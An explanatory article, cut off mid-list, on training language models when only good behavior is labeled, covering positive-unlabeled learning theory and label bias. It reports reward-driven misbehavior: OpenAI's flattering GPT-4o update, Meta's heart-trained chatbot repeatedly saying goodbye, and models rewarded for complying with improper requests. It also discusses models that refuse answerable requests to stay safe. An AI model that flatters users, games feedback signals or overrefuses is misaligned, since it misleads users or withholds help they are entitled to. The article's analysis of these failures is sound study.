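# Aligning language models when only good behavior is reliably labeled

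## What it means to have labels only for good behavior

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Prediction alone does not make a model a good assistant, so developers train it further on conversations and on judgments about those conversations. Alignment means getting the model to behave as its developers intend, and most alignment methods use examples of both what to do and what to avoid.

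Many developers have reliable labels only for good behavior, such as demonstrations written by experts, answers that users praised, or code that passed its tests. They have no comparable labels for bad behavior, or none they trust. The remaining conversations are either logged with good and bad mixed together or have been filtered out. Machine learning researchers have worked on this kind of data since the early 2000s under the name positive-unlabeled (PU) learning. "Positive" here means good, and the aim is to tell good from bad without any confirmed bad examples.

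### Quality and label

A conversation's quality, y, is 1 if the model behaved as desired and 0 if it did not. Its label, s, is 1 if somebody marked the conversation as good and 0 if nobody did. The developer sees s for every conversation but never sees y directly. In their survey of the field, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2020) take s = 1 as proof that y = 1. An unlabeled conversation (s = 0) is either bad or a hidden positive, meaning a good conversation that nobody labeled.

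Medical records have the same gap. They list the diseases doctors have diagnosed and usually omit the ones a patient does not have, so diabetes is missing from the records of both a healthy person and a person with undiagnosed diabetes.

Treating every labeled conversation as good is an assumption, and it can fail when the label is user praise, because users sometimes praise bad answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined two public logs of chatbot use, LMSYS-chat-1M and WildChat. The prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts, and when the researchers read them, they found users thanking the model for going along with improper requests. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training signals for an update of its GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered users so much that the company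 began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have contributed and acknowledges that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. PU methods don't correct such labels, because they assume the positive examples are good.

Users often complain, but their complaints are not a reliable substitute for the missing bad labels. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, which holds over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% were renewed attempts that included some feedback, while 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. But the larger category includes users who were only refining their own first prompt, which need not mean that the answer was bad. Feedback is also hard to detect automatically. On conversations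 that Liu and colleagues had annotated turn by turn, GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the turns containing feedback, and only 61% of the turns it flagged contained any. A newer model would probably detect more, but it would still have to decide whether each complaint was deserved, a judgment the developer lacks.

### Why a label is missing

Sometimes a conversation has no label because nobody reviewed it. Human review is expensive, so a company might have staff read a few hundred conversations out of a log of millions. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive--Unlabeled Learning* (2026) starts from this situation, where human judgments cover a small subset and the remainder is of mixed quality. If the staff choose what to read at random, the unread conversations are as good on average as the whole log, so a missing label is no evidence about quality.

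More often, the user read the answer, took what was useful and moved on without rating it. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down in only about 120 of some 6,300 conversations (2%), which the researchers attributed to people having little reason to interrupt their work. Some users do not know that they can rate answers. *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports a May 2023 survey of ChatGPT users in which 78 respondents had never used the feedback features. The most common reason, given by 34.6% of them, was that they were unaware of the option. The sample was small and not representative, but when a user does not know about the feedback button, a missing rating is not evidence about the quality of the answer.

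Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, model a label as the product of two binary variables: whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was disposed to act. In their example, the label is the user copying the answer, which happens only when both are true. A satisfied user who copies nothing therefore can't be distinguished from a dissatisfied one. The disposition to act also varies with the task. People copy a good factual answer into their notes, but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat, even one they enjoyed. A good conversation's propensity is its chance of getting a label, which depends on how the labels arose.

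Finally, a filter may have removed the conversation before anyone could label it, or removed it from the training set afterwards. Jin and colleagues dropped instructions meant for the image generator Midjourney and users with too little history. They also had the model rewrite answers in response to user feedback, and discarded any rewrite that a scoring model rated below the original. Only the last rule concerns the quality of an answer, and the scoring model can be wrong. Whether a filtered-out conversation is evidence of bad behavior therefore depends on which rule removed it. A developer who records all three kinds of missing label as zeros loses this information, though noting the reason at the time takes almost no effort.

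### Ten thousand conversations

Suppose a developer has a log of 10,000 conversations. The model behaved well in 6,000 of them, and users labeled 1,500 of those as good.

| | Good (y = 1) | Bad (y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled (s = 1) | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Unlabeled (s = 0) | 4,500 | 4,000 | 8,500 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

In the table, the class prior, α, is the share of all conversations that are good, which is 6,000 of 10,000, or 0.6. The label frequency, c, is the share of good conversations that are labeled, which is 1,500 of 6,000, or 0.25. Their product, 0.15, is the share of all conversations that are labeled.

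The developer sees only the right-hand column. The same 1,500 labels would appear there if 3,000 conversations were good and users had labeled half of them. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) points out that labels can be missing because good examples are scarce or because few of them get labeled, and that the data cannot separate the two without further assumptions.

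Labeling all 8,500 unlabeled conversations as bad would be wrong for 4,500 of them, or 53%, which is slightly worse than labeling them by coin toss. Those 4,500 conversations make up three quarters of the model's good behavior.

Labels can be much rarer than in this example, which makes a missing label weaker evidence that a conversation was bad. In the example, 15% of conversations have a positive label, whereas at Google about 2% had a rating of any kind. If the log had only 120 positive labels, 5,880 of the 9,880 unlabeled conversations would be good, or 59.5%, almost the same as the 60% in the whole population.

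### One pool or two

Those counts assume that the labeled conversations came from the log. The developer started with one pool of conversations, users labeled some of the good ones, and the rest became the unlabeled set. Bekker and Davis call this the single-training-set scenario; other authors call it "one-sample".

Positives can also come from a separate source from the unlabeled data. A company might pay experts to write good conversations and draw a random sample of real traffic as the unlabeled set. This is called the case-control or "two-sample" setting. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) gives the example of an app whose existing users are the positives, while a random draw from a broader pool of people supplies the unlabeled examples. That draw keeps all its positives, so it has the same mix of positives and negatives as the population.

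The distinction sounds pedantic until one counts. Take 1,500 positives and 8,500 unlabeled conversations in both settings, with 60% of the population good. If the positives came out of the pool, 4,500 of the unlabeled are good. If the 8,500 are a fresh sample of the population, about 5,100 are good and 3,400 bad. "The share of good conversations" is therefore 60% in one sentence and 53% in another, and both are correct. For the remainder of a single pool the share is

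(1 − c)α / (1 − cα) = (0.75 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53.

The formula comes from *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which compared many PU methods under common conditions. Methods designed for two samples became significantly less accurate on single-pool data unless the researchers adapted them. The experiments used standard classification data such as small images, but the cause is arithmetic and does not depend on the kind of data. Given α = 0.6, a two-sample method would assume that the 8,500 unlabeled conversations include 5,100 good and 3,400 bad ones, when there are actually 4,500 good and 4,000 bad. The simplest fix is to add the 1,500 labeled conversations back to the unlabeled pool before using such a method, which brings the pool to 10,000 conversations, 60% of them good.

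The label frequency, c, also changes. In the two-sample version, the combined data contain 6,600 good conversations, 1,500 of them labeled, so c is about 0.23. Because α and c depend on the pool they describe, it helps to check which pool a paper or software package uses before taking a value from it.

### What the labels train

The policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual training sequence.

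Alignment begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers train the model on example responses, and each update makes the next word of the example more probable given the words before it. SFT needs only good examples, but it never shows the model which responses to avoid.

A reward model is a separate model, usually built from a language model, that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. Developers train it on human judgments. The policy, which is the language model being aligned, then writes many responses. Developers score these with the reward model and adjust the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, so the policy learns the reward model's mistakes. Developers also use reward models to filter data, so a poor one can determine which conversations go into the next round of training.

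Preference optimization raises the probability of preferred responses relative to dispreferred ones. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses no separate reward model. DPO takes the ratio of a response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under a frozen earlier copy, and treats the logarithm of that ratio, times a constant, as the response's reward. Training then widens the gap in reward between the preferred and dispreferred responses to the same prompt. Later variants accept single responses, each marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, instead of pairs. All of these methods need dispreferred responses, and a developer with no bad labels will naturally look for them in the unlabeled pool.

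### Four ways to treat the unlabeled conversations

The developer with 8,500 unlabeled conversations can ignore them and run SFT on the 1,500 labeled good ones. This avoids penalizing unlabeled good conversations, but it leaves three quarters of the good conversations unused and gives the policy no direct training signal from the 4,000 bad ones.

Counting all unlabeled conversations as bad lets the developer use ordinary tools without modification, which is why people keep doing it even though Bekker and Davis call the assumption naive and plainly false. If every good conversation were equally likely to be labeled, a classifier trained this way would still rank conversations correctly, but its scores would be too low. In the running example, a conversation that is certainly good would score 0.25. However, users seldom label good conversations that evenly. In preference training, the assumption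 penalizes good behavior. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, trained models to write like one particular user and considered treating everyone else's writing as thumbs-down. They argue that this penalizes whatever the users have in common, including basic competence at the task.

To correct for the mixture, Ma and colleagues keep the unlabeled conversations and use a formula from PU learning to subtract what the hidden positives contribute. They can do this because the labeled positives show what good conversations look like and α gives the amount to subtract. Errors in the estimate of α, or in the developer's account of how the labels arose, make the correction less accurate.

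The developer can also collect some negative labels. Wang, Wu and colleagues remark that anyone who can obtain negative examples can use ordinary supervised learning, often with much better results. A careful reviewer who read 200 randomly chosen unlabeled conversations would find about 94 bad ones. For many teams that is a few days' work, and it is worth estimating the effort before building anything more elaborate. Collecting negative labels becomes much harder when failures are rare, or when even an expert cannot tell a bad answer from a good one by reading it.

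## Whether good examples alone can be enough

A developer who cannot collect negative labels needs to know how much a model can learn from good examples alone. Theorists have studied a version of this problem since 1967, when E. Mark Gold modeled a learner who hears only correct sentences of an unknown language and must work out which language it is. In this work, a language is defined as a set of strings, so the results apply equally to a set of good responses.

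### Gold's game

Gold's game has a teacher and a learner, who both know a list of candidate languages. The teacher secretly picks one and presents its sentences in any order, with repeats allowed, as long as every sentence eventually appears. After each sentence the learner guesses a candidate, and nobody tells it whether the guess was right. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on the right language and never changes its guess again, whichever candidate and order the teacher chose. Gold called this identification in the limit.

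Suppose a learner must choose among rules about how long a chatbot's answers may be. Rule 1 allows one sentence, rule 2 allows up to two, and so on without end, while one further rule allows any length. If the true limit is five sentences and the learner guesses "any length", every good answer it sees will fit that guess. Only an answer longer than five sentences and marked as bad could correct it, and the teacher never shows one.

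A cautious learner could guess that the limit is the length of the longest answer so far. That works for every rule with a limit, but if the true rule is "any length", longer answers keep arriving and the learner never stops changing its guess. Cleverer strategies fail too. Johnson (2004) explains why in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, using a plain version of Gold's proof. The teacher presents one-sentence answers until the learner settles on "at most one sentence", then adds two-sentence answers until it settles on "at most two sentences", and so on. If the learner never settles on the rule at some stage, the teacher stays there, and the learner has failed on that rule. Otherwise, the teacher ends up presenting answers of every length, and the learner has failed on "any length" because it kept changing its guess.

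In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when a learner can identify the right rule from a list of candidates using good examples alone. Every candidate needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of answers that it accepts but that no stricter candidate accepts in full. For the five-sentence rule, a single five-sentence answer is enough, because rules 1 to 4 all exclude it. "Any length" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of answers has a longest one, and the rule with that length as its limit accepts the whole set.

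The difficulty comes from how the candidate languages overlap. Johnson points out that the complexity of any single language is irrelevant, and that even an infinite list of languages would be easy to handle if no two shared a sentence, since the first sentence would identify the right one.

### Producing good responses is easier

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's setup but changed the learner's task from identifying the language to generating sentences in it. The learner must produce sentences it has not yet seen, and from some point on all of them must be correct. They proved that a single algorithm achieves this for every countable list of infinite languages, meaning any list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

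This is easy with the length rules, because a new one-sentence answer is good under every rule. The learner can keep writing such answers without ever learning the actual limit. In general, the candidate languages may not share a supply of outputs like this. In that case, the algorithm keeps a series of provisional languages that fit the examples so far and refines the series as more examples arrive. Because it can never be sure which language is the true one, it may end up generating from smaller and smaller parts of the true language.

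Identifying a set of strings and generating strings from it are different tasks, even with only two candidate sets. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings. A learner that has seen only even-length strings, however many, cannot determine whether odd lengths are allowed, so no fixed number of examples guarantees a correct identification. But the learner can keep producing even-length strings and never be wrong.

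The result depends on the list being countable. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) describes larger collections that each permit generation on their own but not when combined. This limit matters little for software, because finite programs can express only countably many rules.

### Detecting bad responses

A developer also wants to know whether a model ever misbehaves. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies this question in Gold's framework. The unknown language K contains all correct statements, and G is the set of everything the model can output. The detector sees examples from K one at a time and can check whether any given statement is in G. After each example, it must say whether the model hallucinates, meaning that G contains something outside K. It succeeds if, after some point,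 its answers are always right. The proof doesn't require K to be about facts, so K could also be the set of acceptable responses.

The theorem is that a detector exists for a list of candidates exactly when a learner can identify languages from that list.

A successful identifier can be used to build a detector. The detector passes each example to the identifier, whose guess eventually settles on K. Meanwhile, the detector searches all possible statements in a fixed order for one that the model can output but the guessed language excludes. If the model has a bad output, the search reaches it after finitely many steps.

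The other half of the argument builds an identifier from a detector. The examples eventually rule out any candidate that lacks a member of K, but they never conflict with a candidate that contains all of K and more. To remove these oversized candidates, the identifier runs the detector on each candidate as if it were the model's output. The detector eventually reports a hallucination for an oversized candidate because some of its statements are outside K. The identifier names the earliest candidate on the list that passes both tests. Only finitely many candidates come before K, and each eventually fails one test for good.

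Since identification fails for most lists, detection from correct statements alone fails for them too. Under the length rules, for example, a model that writes answers of every length is acceptable only if the true rule is "any length", and no finite set of good answers can establish that.

Some lists do allow detection. The list of sets of multiples (all multiples of 1, all multiples of 2, and so on) meets Angluin's condition. The number 6, for example, is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, since any set on the list that contains 6 also contains all of its multiples. A learner that always guesses the multiples of the smallest number seen so far will eventually be right. Karbasi and colleagues use this list as an example where no detector exists, which appears to be a mistake.

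Labeled negatives remove the obstacle for every countable list. The teacher goes through all possible statements and marks each as correct or incorrect, and the detector raises an alarm once the teacher marks as incorrect a statement the model can output. The teacher eventually reaches any bad output the model has, so the alarm sounds if and only if the model has one.

Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. The support is limited because the procedure catches only bad outputs that somebody has already labeled, and its guarantee requires labels for every possible statement. They acknowledge that the number of negative labels a practical detector would need is an open problem.

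### Validity against coverage

A model can avoid every bad response by saying very little. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) give the extreme example of a model that only outputs "I am a language model". They ask whether a model trained on random correct examples can achieve both validity and full coverage. As the training set grows, validity requires the probability that the model can output anything incorrect to fall to zero, and coverage requires the probability that it can output every correct string not in the training set to rise to one.

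For most lists of candidate languages, no training method achieves both properties. The proof covers models for which one can determine whether a given string is a possible output, including models built on next-word prediction. If such a model had both properties, one could use its outputs to identify languages that Angluin showed to be unidentifiable. When training also includes negative examples, both properties are achievable for every countable list.

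*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) reached a similar conclusion using its own definition of exhaustive generation. Weaker kinds of coverage are easier to achieve. Karbasi and colleagues cite work by Peale, Raman and Reingold showing that "representative" generation is possible for every countable list.

In alignment, the danger is that a model will keep to a narrow range of safe responses and refuse or deflect many requests it could have answered well. Such a model would get a perfect score on a test that counts only bad responses.

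### Allowing a small error rate

Gold requires the learner to be exactly right, but the standard in statistical learning theory is weaker. There, the learner receives a fixed number of randomly drawn good examples and must, with high probability, produce a classifier that makes few errors on the whole population of good and bad examples.

This change makes the length rules easy to learn. The learner accepts any answer no longer than the longest one it has seen. It never accepts a bad answer, and it wrongly rejects only good answers longer than any in its sample. If the running example's 1,500 labeled conversations are drawn at random from the good ones, there is a 95% chance that the learner wrongly rejects at most 0.2% of good answers.

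Other simple rules cannot be learned from good examples alone. Suppose each conversation is plotted by two scores, and a straight line separates good from bad. If the conversations lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest, so the good examples give no information about whether an unseen conversation is good. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) summarizes earlier work as showing that almost no interesting families of rules can be learned from positive examples alone.

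The exact condition for learning a family of rules depends on its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the rules can divide in every possible way. When both good and bad examples are labeled, a finite VC dimension is enough. When only good examples are labeled, the VC dimension must stay finite even after the family is expanded to include every rule that requires several of the original rules to hold at once. Rules that set an acceptable range for each score meet this condition because combining ranges gives another range, but rules that divide examples with a straight line do not, because combining them gives polygons with any number of sides.

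*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that the condition becomes stricter still if the learner's answer must belong to the original family. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) proves that if the learner also may not use randomness, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot always settle whether learning is possible. The examples in that proof need sets far larger than the set of all possible conversations, so developers can ignore this complication.

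### What unlabeled conversations add

Denis (1998), in *PAC Learning from Positive Statistical Queries*, argued that learning from positives requires extra information about the population, and defined a model in which unlabeled examples supply it. Later work showed that, with unlabeled examples, every family with finite VC dimension becomes learnable if some rule in the family is exactly right and the labeled positives are a random sample of the good examples. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* analyzes the method, which considers only rules that accept all the labeled positives and picks the one that accepts the fewest unlabeled examples. In the circle example, a point that is common in the unlabeled pool but never appears among many labeled positives is probably bad.

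The guarantee weakens when no rule in the family is exactly right and the developer doesn't know α, the share of good conversations. The lowest error rate any method can then guarantee is the best rule's error rate multiplied by the ratio of the larger class to the smaller one. This multiplier disappears if the developer knows α. When 60% of conversations are good, the multiplier is 1.5. When 98% are good, it is 49, so if the best rule errs on 1% of conversations, the lowest error rate that can be guaranteed is 49%.

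Lee and colleagues proved that the unlabeled pool can differ from real traffic and still be enough to learn any family of rules with finite VC dimension, provided that whatever is common in real traffic is not too rare in the pool. For example, the pool could be half real traffic and half irrelevant text. The usual approach of choosing the rule that best fits the data can fail here, so they designed a different algorithm.

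### Applying the theory to real models

Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications make the negative result stronger, since their detector has unlimited computing power and error-free examples and still fails. They also note that the result holds for randomly drawn data. But the demand for exactness makes the result weaker. A model counts as hallucinating if it can produce even one bad output, however improbable, and most language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any string. Developers usually need to know how often a model misbehaves. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could tell if hallucinations exceed a given threshold.

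Prior knowledge is a larger difference. The theory compares pretraining to seeing only correct statements, but web text includes scams, insults and false claims, often with replies explaining what is wrong with them. A pretrained model therefore starts with much information about bad behavior, and the good examples may only have to select a standard it has already learned. This prior knowledge helps to the extent that it rules out candidate rules. Johnson stresses that Gold's theorem applies to learners with any built-in preference, so preferring simple or narrow rules does not avoid the problem if the troublesome candidates remain possible.

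Pretraining is therefore less useful when a standard is specific to the developer than when it is widely shared. For example, a pharmacy might train a chatbot on 1,500 good conversations, none of which gives a dose for a child. The pharmacy may forbid such answers, or perhaps no parent asked. The model learned what a children's dose is in pretraining, but neither pretraining nor the examples show whether the pharmacy allows the chatbot to give one.

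A model trained on those conversations can still behave well by referring every such question to a pharmacist. A monitor has a harder task because it must judge any children's dose the model gives. A one-class detector, which flags whatever departs from the good examples, would probably flag both correct, permitted doses and forbidden ones. The unlabeled log could help determine whether the policy permits such doses. If the chatbot had given hundreds of children's doses and users had praised none, that would be evidence against those answers, provided parents were as likely as other customers to praise a good one.

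## How the good examples came to be labeled

In the pharmacy example, missing praise was evidence against the chatbot's answers only if parents praise good answers as often as other customers do. All learning from good and unlabeled conversations needs a similar assumption. Bekker and Davis note that telling unlabeled good conversations from bad ones requires an assumption about how labels arise, how good and bad examples differ, or both.

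### SCAR, SAR and hidden causes

Let x stand for everything the developer has recorded about a conversation, such as its text, topic and length. The propensity is the chance that a good conversation with those features gets a label:

e(x) = Pr(s = 1 | y = 1, x)

The vertical bar means "given that". Averaged over all good conversations, the propensity equals the label frequency, c.

Most PU methods assume that labels are selected completely at random (SCAR), which means that every good conversation has the same propensity:

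e(x) = c for every x

Under the weaker assumption of selection at random (SAR), the propensity may vary, but only with the recorded features. If u stands for anything the developer did not record, SAR requires that knowing u would change nothing:

Pr(s = 1 | y = 1, x, u) = e(x)

SAR can hold even if users label good jokes more often than good tax advice, as long as the log records which conversations were jokes. It fails when labeling depends on something the log doesn't record, such as the user's mood, or the user's device if the phone app hides the rating button. The two sides of the equation then differ for some u.

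The remaining cases have no agreed name. Bekker and colleagues use "selected not at random" (SNAR) when labeling depends on how likely an example is to be good, even after accounting for its recorded features. Kumar and Lambert (2023), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, use SNAR for any varying propensity, including everything most authors call SAR. A method advertised for "SNAR data" may therefore not protect against hidden causes.

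Unequal propensities make the labeled set unrepresentative of the good conversations. Suppose the 6,000 good conversations in the running example consist of 4,000 factual answers and 2,000 friendly chats, and users labeled 400 of the factual answers and 1,100 of the chats. The propensities are 0.10 and 0.55, and c is still 0.25. Chats make up a third of the good conversations but 73% of the labeled ones. In general, a conversation type's share of the labeled set is its share of the good conversations multiplied by e(x)/c, which is 2.2 for chats and 0.4 for factual answers.

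SCAR can hold even when the good conversations vary. Kumar and Lambert give the example of diabetes patients, who have either type 1 or type 2. SCAR can hold if the two types occur in a ratio of 30 to 70 among both the labeled and the undiagnosed patients, but not if the ratio is 30 to 70 in one group and 80 to 20 in the other.

### When a model of labels also ranks by quality

A developer can always train a model to predict which conversations get labels, since the log records s for every conversation. Whether that model says anything about quality depends on a short derivation, which *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) sets out. A labeled conversation is either good or bad, so the chance of a label is the sum of two parts:

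Pr(s = 1 | x) = Pr(s = 1 | y = 1, x) · Pr(y = 1 | x) + Pr(s = 1 | y = 0, x) · Pr(y = 0 | x)

PU learning assumes that nobody labels a bad conversation as good, so the second part is zero. The first factor that remains is the propensity, which leaves

Pr(s = 1 | x) = e(x) · Pr(y = 1 | x)

Under SCAR, e(x) is a constant, c. The chance that a conversation is labeled is then c times the chance that it is good, so both rank conversations in the same order. A classifier trained with every unlabeled conversation marked as bad can therefore still rank correctly, and dividing its output by c recovers the chance of being good.

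When propensities differ, the ranking can reverse. Suppose a chatbot's factual answer has a 0.9 chance of being good and its cheery farewell has a 0.6 chance. Users rarely react to facts, so a good factual answer has a propensity of 0.0005, while a good farewell has a propensity of 0.003.

| | Chance of being good | Propensity | Chance of a label | Chance of a label if both propensities were 0.001 |
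|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | 0.9 | 0.0005 | 0.00045 | 0.0009 |
| Cheery farewell | 0.6 | 0.003 | 0.0018 | 0.0006 |

The farewell is four times as likely to be labeled, although it is less likely to be good. If the propensities were equal, the factual answer would score higher. The order reverses because the farewell's advantage in propensity (6 to 1) is larger than the factual answer's advantage in quality (1.5 to 1). More data would not change the order, since a model that predicted labels perfectly would give exactly these scores.

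Some departures from SCAR don't change the ranking. If propensity depends only on the topic, the model still ranks conversations correctly within each topic, and errors arise only in comparisons between topics. The ranking also stays correct if propensity rises with the chance of being good, because the product of the two also rises. Bekker and Davis call this the probabilistic gap assumption, and their example is that users are more likely to click on ads that interest them more. Even then, dividing by c no longer gives the correct probabilities. Neither condition holds when users react mainly to an answer's tone.

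### Heart reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a deployed system trained on this kind of label. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message and choose a heart, which the paper calls a Love Reaction. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one.

The researchers chose hearts partly because they predicted whether people kept using the chatbot. Each increase of ten percentage points in the rate at which a new user sent hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for first-day use, but this is still a correlation. People who enjoy chatting with a bot may be more inclined both to send hearts and to return.

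To train a reward model, the researchers collected a million examples, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. They labeled a message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. They upsampled hearts from 0.1% to 10% of the examples, which gave 100,000 ones and 900,000 zeros. This gave the model more hearts to learn from, but hidden positives, the good messages that received no heart, were still labeled 0. If 60% of Meta AI's messages were good, as in the running example, about 540,000 of the zeros would belong to good messages.

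Given one message with a heart and one without, the resulting model, P[Love], scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling factual from non-factual responses. When the researchers read the training data, they found hearts on encouraging messages, on messages that closed a conversation warmly, and on factual answers that users took to be correct. The highest-scoring responses were often empathetic messages or farewells.

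P[Love] also gave low scores to some valid refusals. Users seldom send a heart after a refusal, even a valid one, so a good refusal has a propensity close to zero. The researchers tried removing such examples from the training data with a small safety classifier, but this reduced the bias only slightly, so they left the data largely unfiltered.

They then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Meta's Llama 3 70B model, which differed only in the weight on P[Love]. All three also learned from a helpfulness reward with weight 0.7 and a safety reward with weight 0.3, both trained on expert annotators' judgments. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

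| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that even these large tests leave some uncertainty. A 28% increase means going from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. For the 9.7% increase, the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%.

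The increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where hearts were already most common. Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a high-scoring response to a user's greeting said how nice it had been to chat and wished the user a wonderful day. The version with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish.

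The goodbyes come from the training data, in which messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people tend to send hearts as they leave. A good farewell therefore has a high propensity to be labeled, and a model trained to attract hearts learns to end conversations. The data cannot show how much of the twofold difference is due to propensity and how much to quality, but a farewell in reply to a greeting is plainly a worse answer.

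Han and colleagues do not claim that hearts measure true satisfaction. They relied on the separate safety and helpfulness rewards to limit the effect of P[Love]'s errors, and they judged the version with weight 0.1 a reasonable balance, with little loss of helpfulness and no repetitive goodbyes. For future work, they suggest a stricter rule that would give an answer credit for its predicted hearts only if the helpfulness model already scored it highly.

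Han and colleagues' strongest evidence for P[Love] is how well it predicted live reactions. They took ten earlier versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to attract hearts, scored their responses to the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the average scores with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. Because the prompts were the same, differences in propensity between topics affected all versions alike. Differences in tone do not cancel, however, and a warmer version can attract more hearts without giving better answers. The correlation shows that P[Love] predicts hearts, but not that hearts track quality. They warn that the score mainly captures positive tone and recommend using it alongside checks of factuality, helpfulness and safety.

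They also checked whether the reward model was less accurate when trained on separate conversations instead of pairs of answers to the same prompt. On a public dataset, its accuracy was only about 3% lower. But every answer in that experiment had been accepted or rejected, so it did not test what happens when most zeros are just missing reactions.

### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

OpenAI also added user reactions to training before releasing the flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. It believes that this and its other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

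The warning signs before release came from expert testers, some of whom felt that the model was slightly off. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, so it released the update based on the users' reactions. The user trials relied partly on thumbs ratings, so they could easily share the bias of the training signal. A live test that counts reactions is a poor check on a model trained to attract them, and the same caution applies to Meta's increases in hearts.

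Flattery also breaks an assumption that the farewell example left alone. If users give a thumbs-up to bad answers, the second part of the derivation is no longer zero. With b(x) as the chance that a bad conversation gets a positive label, the full expression is

Pr(s = 1 | x) = e(x) · Pr(y = 1 | x) + b(x) · Pr(y = 0 | x)

Correcting for propensity removes the distortion in the first term but does not change the second. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that the second term can matter in practice. It looked for conversations with an AI assistant that could disempower the user, for instance by distorting the user's picture of reality. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users may not notice the harm when they rate the answer.

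### Missing clicks in recommender systems

Researchers who build recommender systems met the same problem earlier with clicks. In *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019) assume that a user clicks on an item if and only if the user has been exposed to it and finds it relevant. The chance of a click is the chance of exposure times the chance of relevance, which is the equation for labels with exposure in place of propensity. A missing click may mean only that the user never saw the item, and popular items get clicks partly because the system shows them often.

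Saito and colleagues proved that two common remedies are biased. One gives every click the same extra weight, which cannot be right for all items when their exposure differs. The other gives more weight to items the user probably saw, because a missing click on those is more informative, but the system then learns mainly from popular items and predicts poorly for rare ones. Saito and colleagues instead weight each click by the inverse of the item's chance of exposure. The same approach can be applied to reward models as propensity-weighted training.

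The problem is harder for chatbots than for video services. A video service can at least log what it put on the screen. A chatbot's user has nearly always seen the answer, but the user's readiness to react varies, and no log records it. In Wang and colleagues' model of copied answers, this readiness takes the place of exposure.

### Testing SCAR

It would help to know whether SCAR holds before choosing a method. Methods that allow for varying propensities have to estimate them, which can slow training and lower accuracy when the propensities are in fact equal. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, compared a SAR method with a SCAR method on seven datasets where SCAR was true. The SAR method took about 3 to 14 times as long to train. Accuracy was similar on most datasets, but on a set of small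 photographs it was 72% for the SAR method and 81% for the SCAR method.

Their test uses the fact that, under SCAR, labeled examples are a random sample of the good ones and should have the same mix of features. The developer cannot see which examples are good, so the test has to guess. With the running example's numbers, it works as follows:

1. Take α = 0.6 as known, which implies 6,000 good conversations and a label frequency of 0.25.
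2. Train a classifier to predict which conversations have labels, and rank the 8,500 unlabeled ones by its score.
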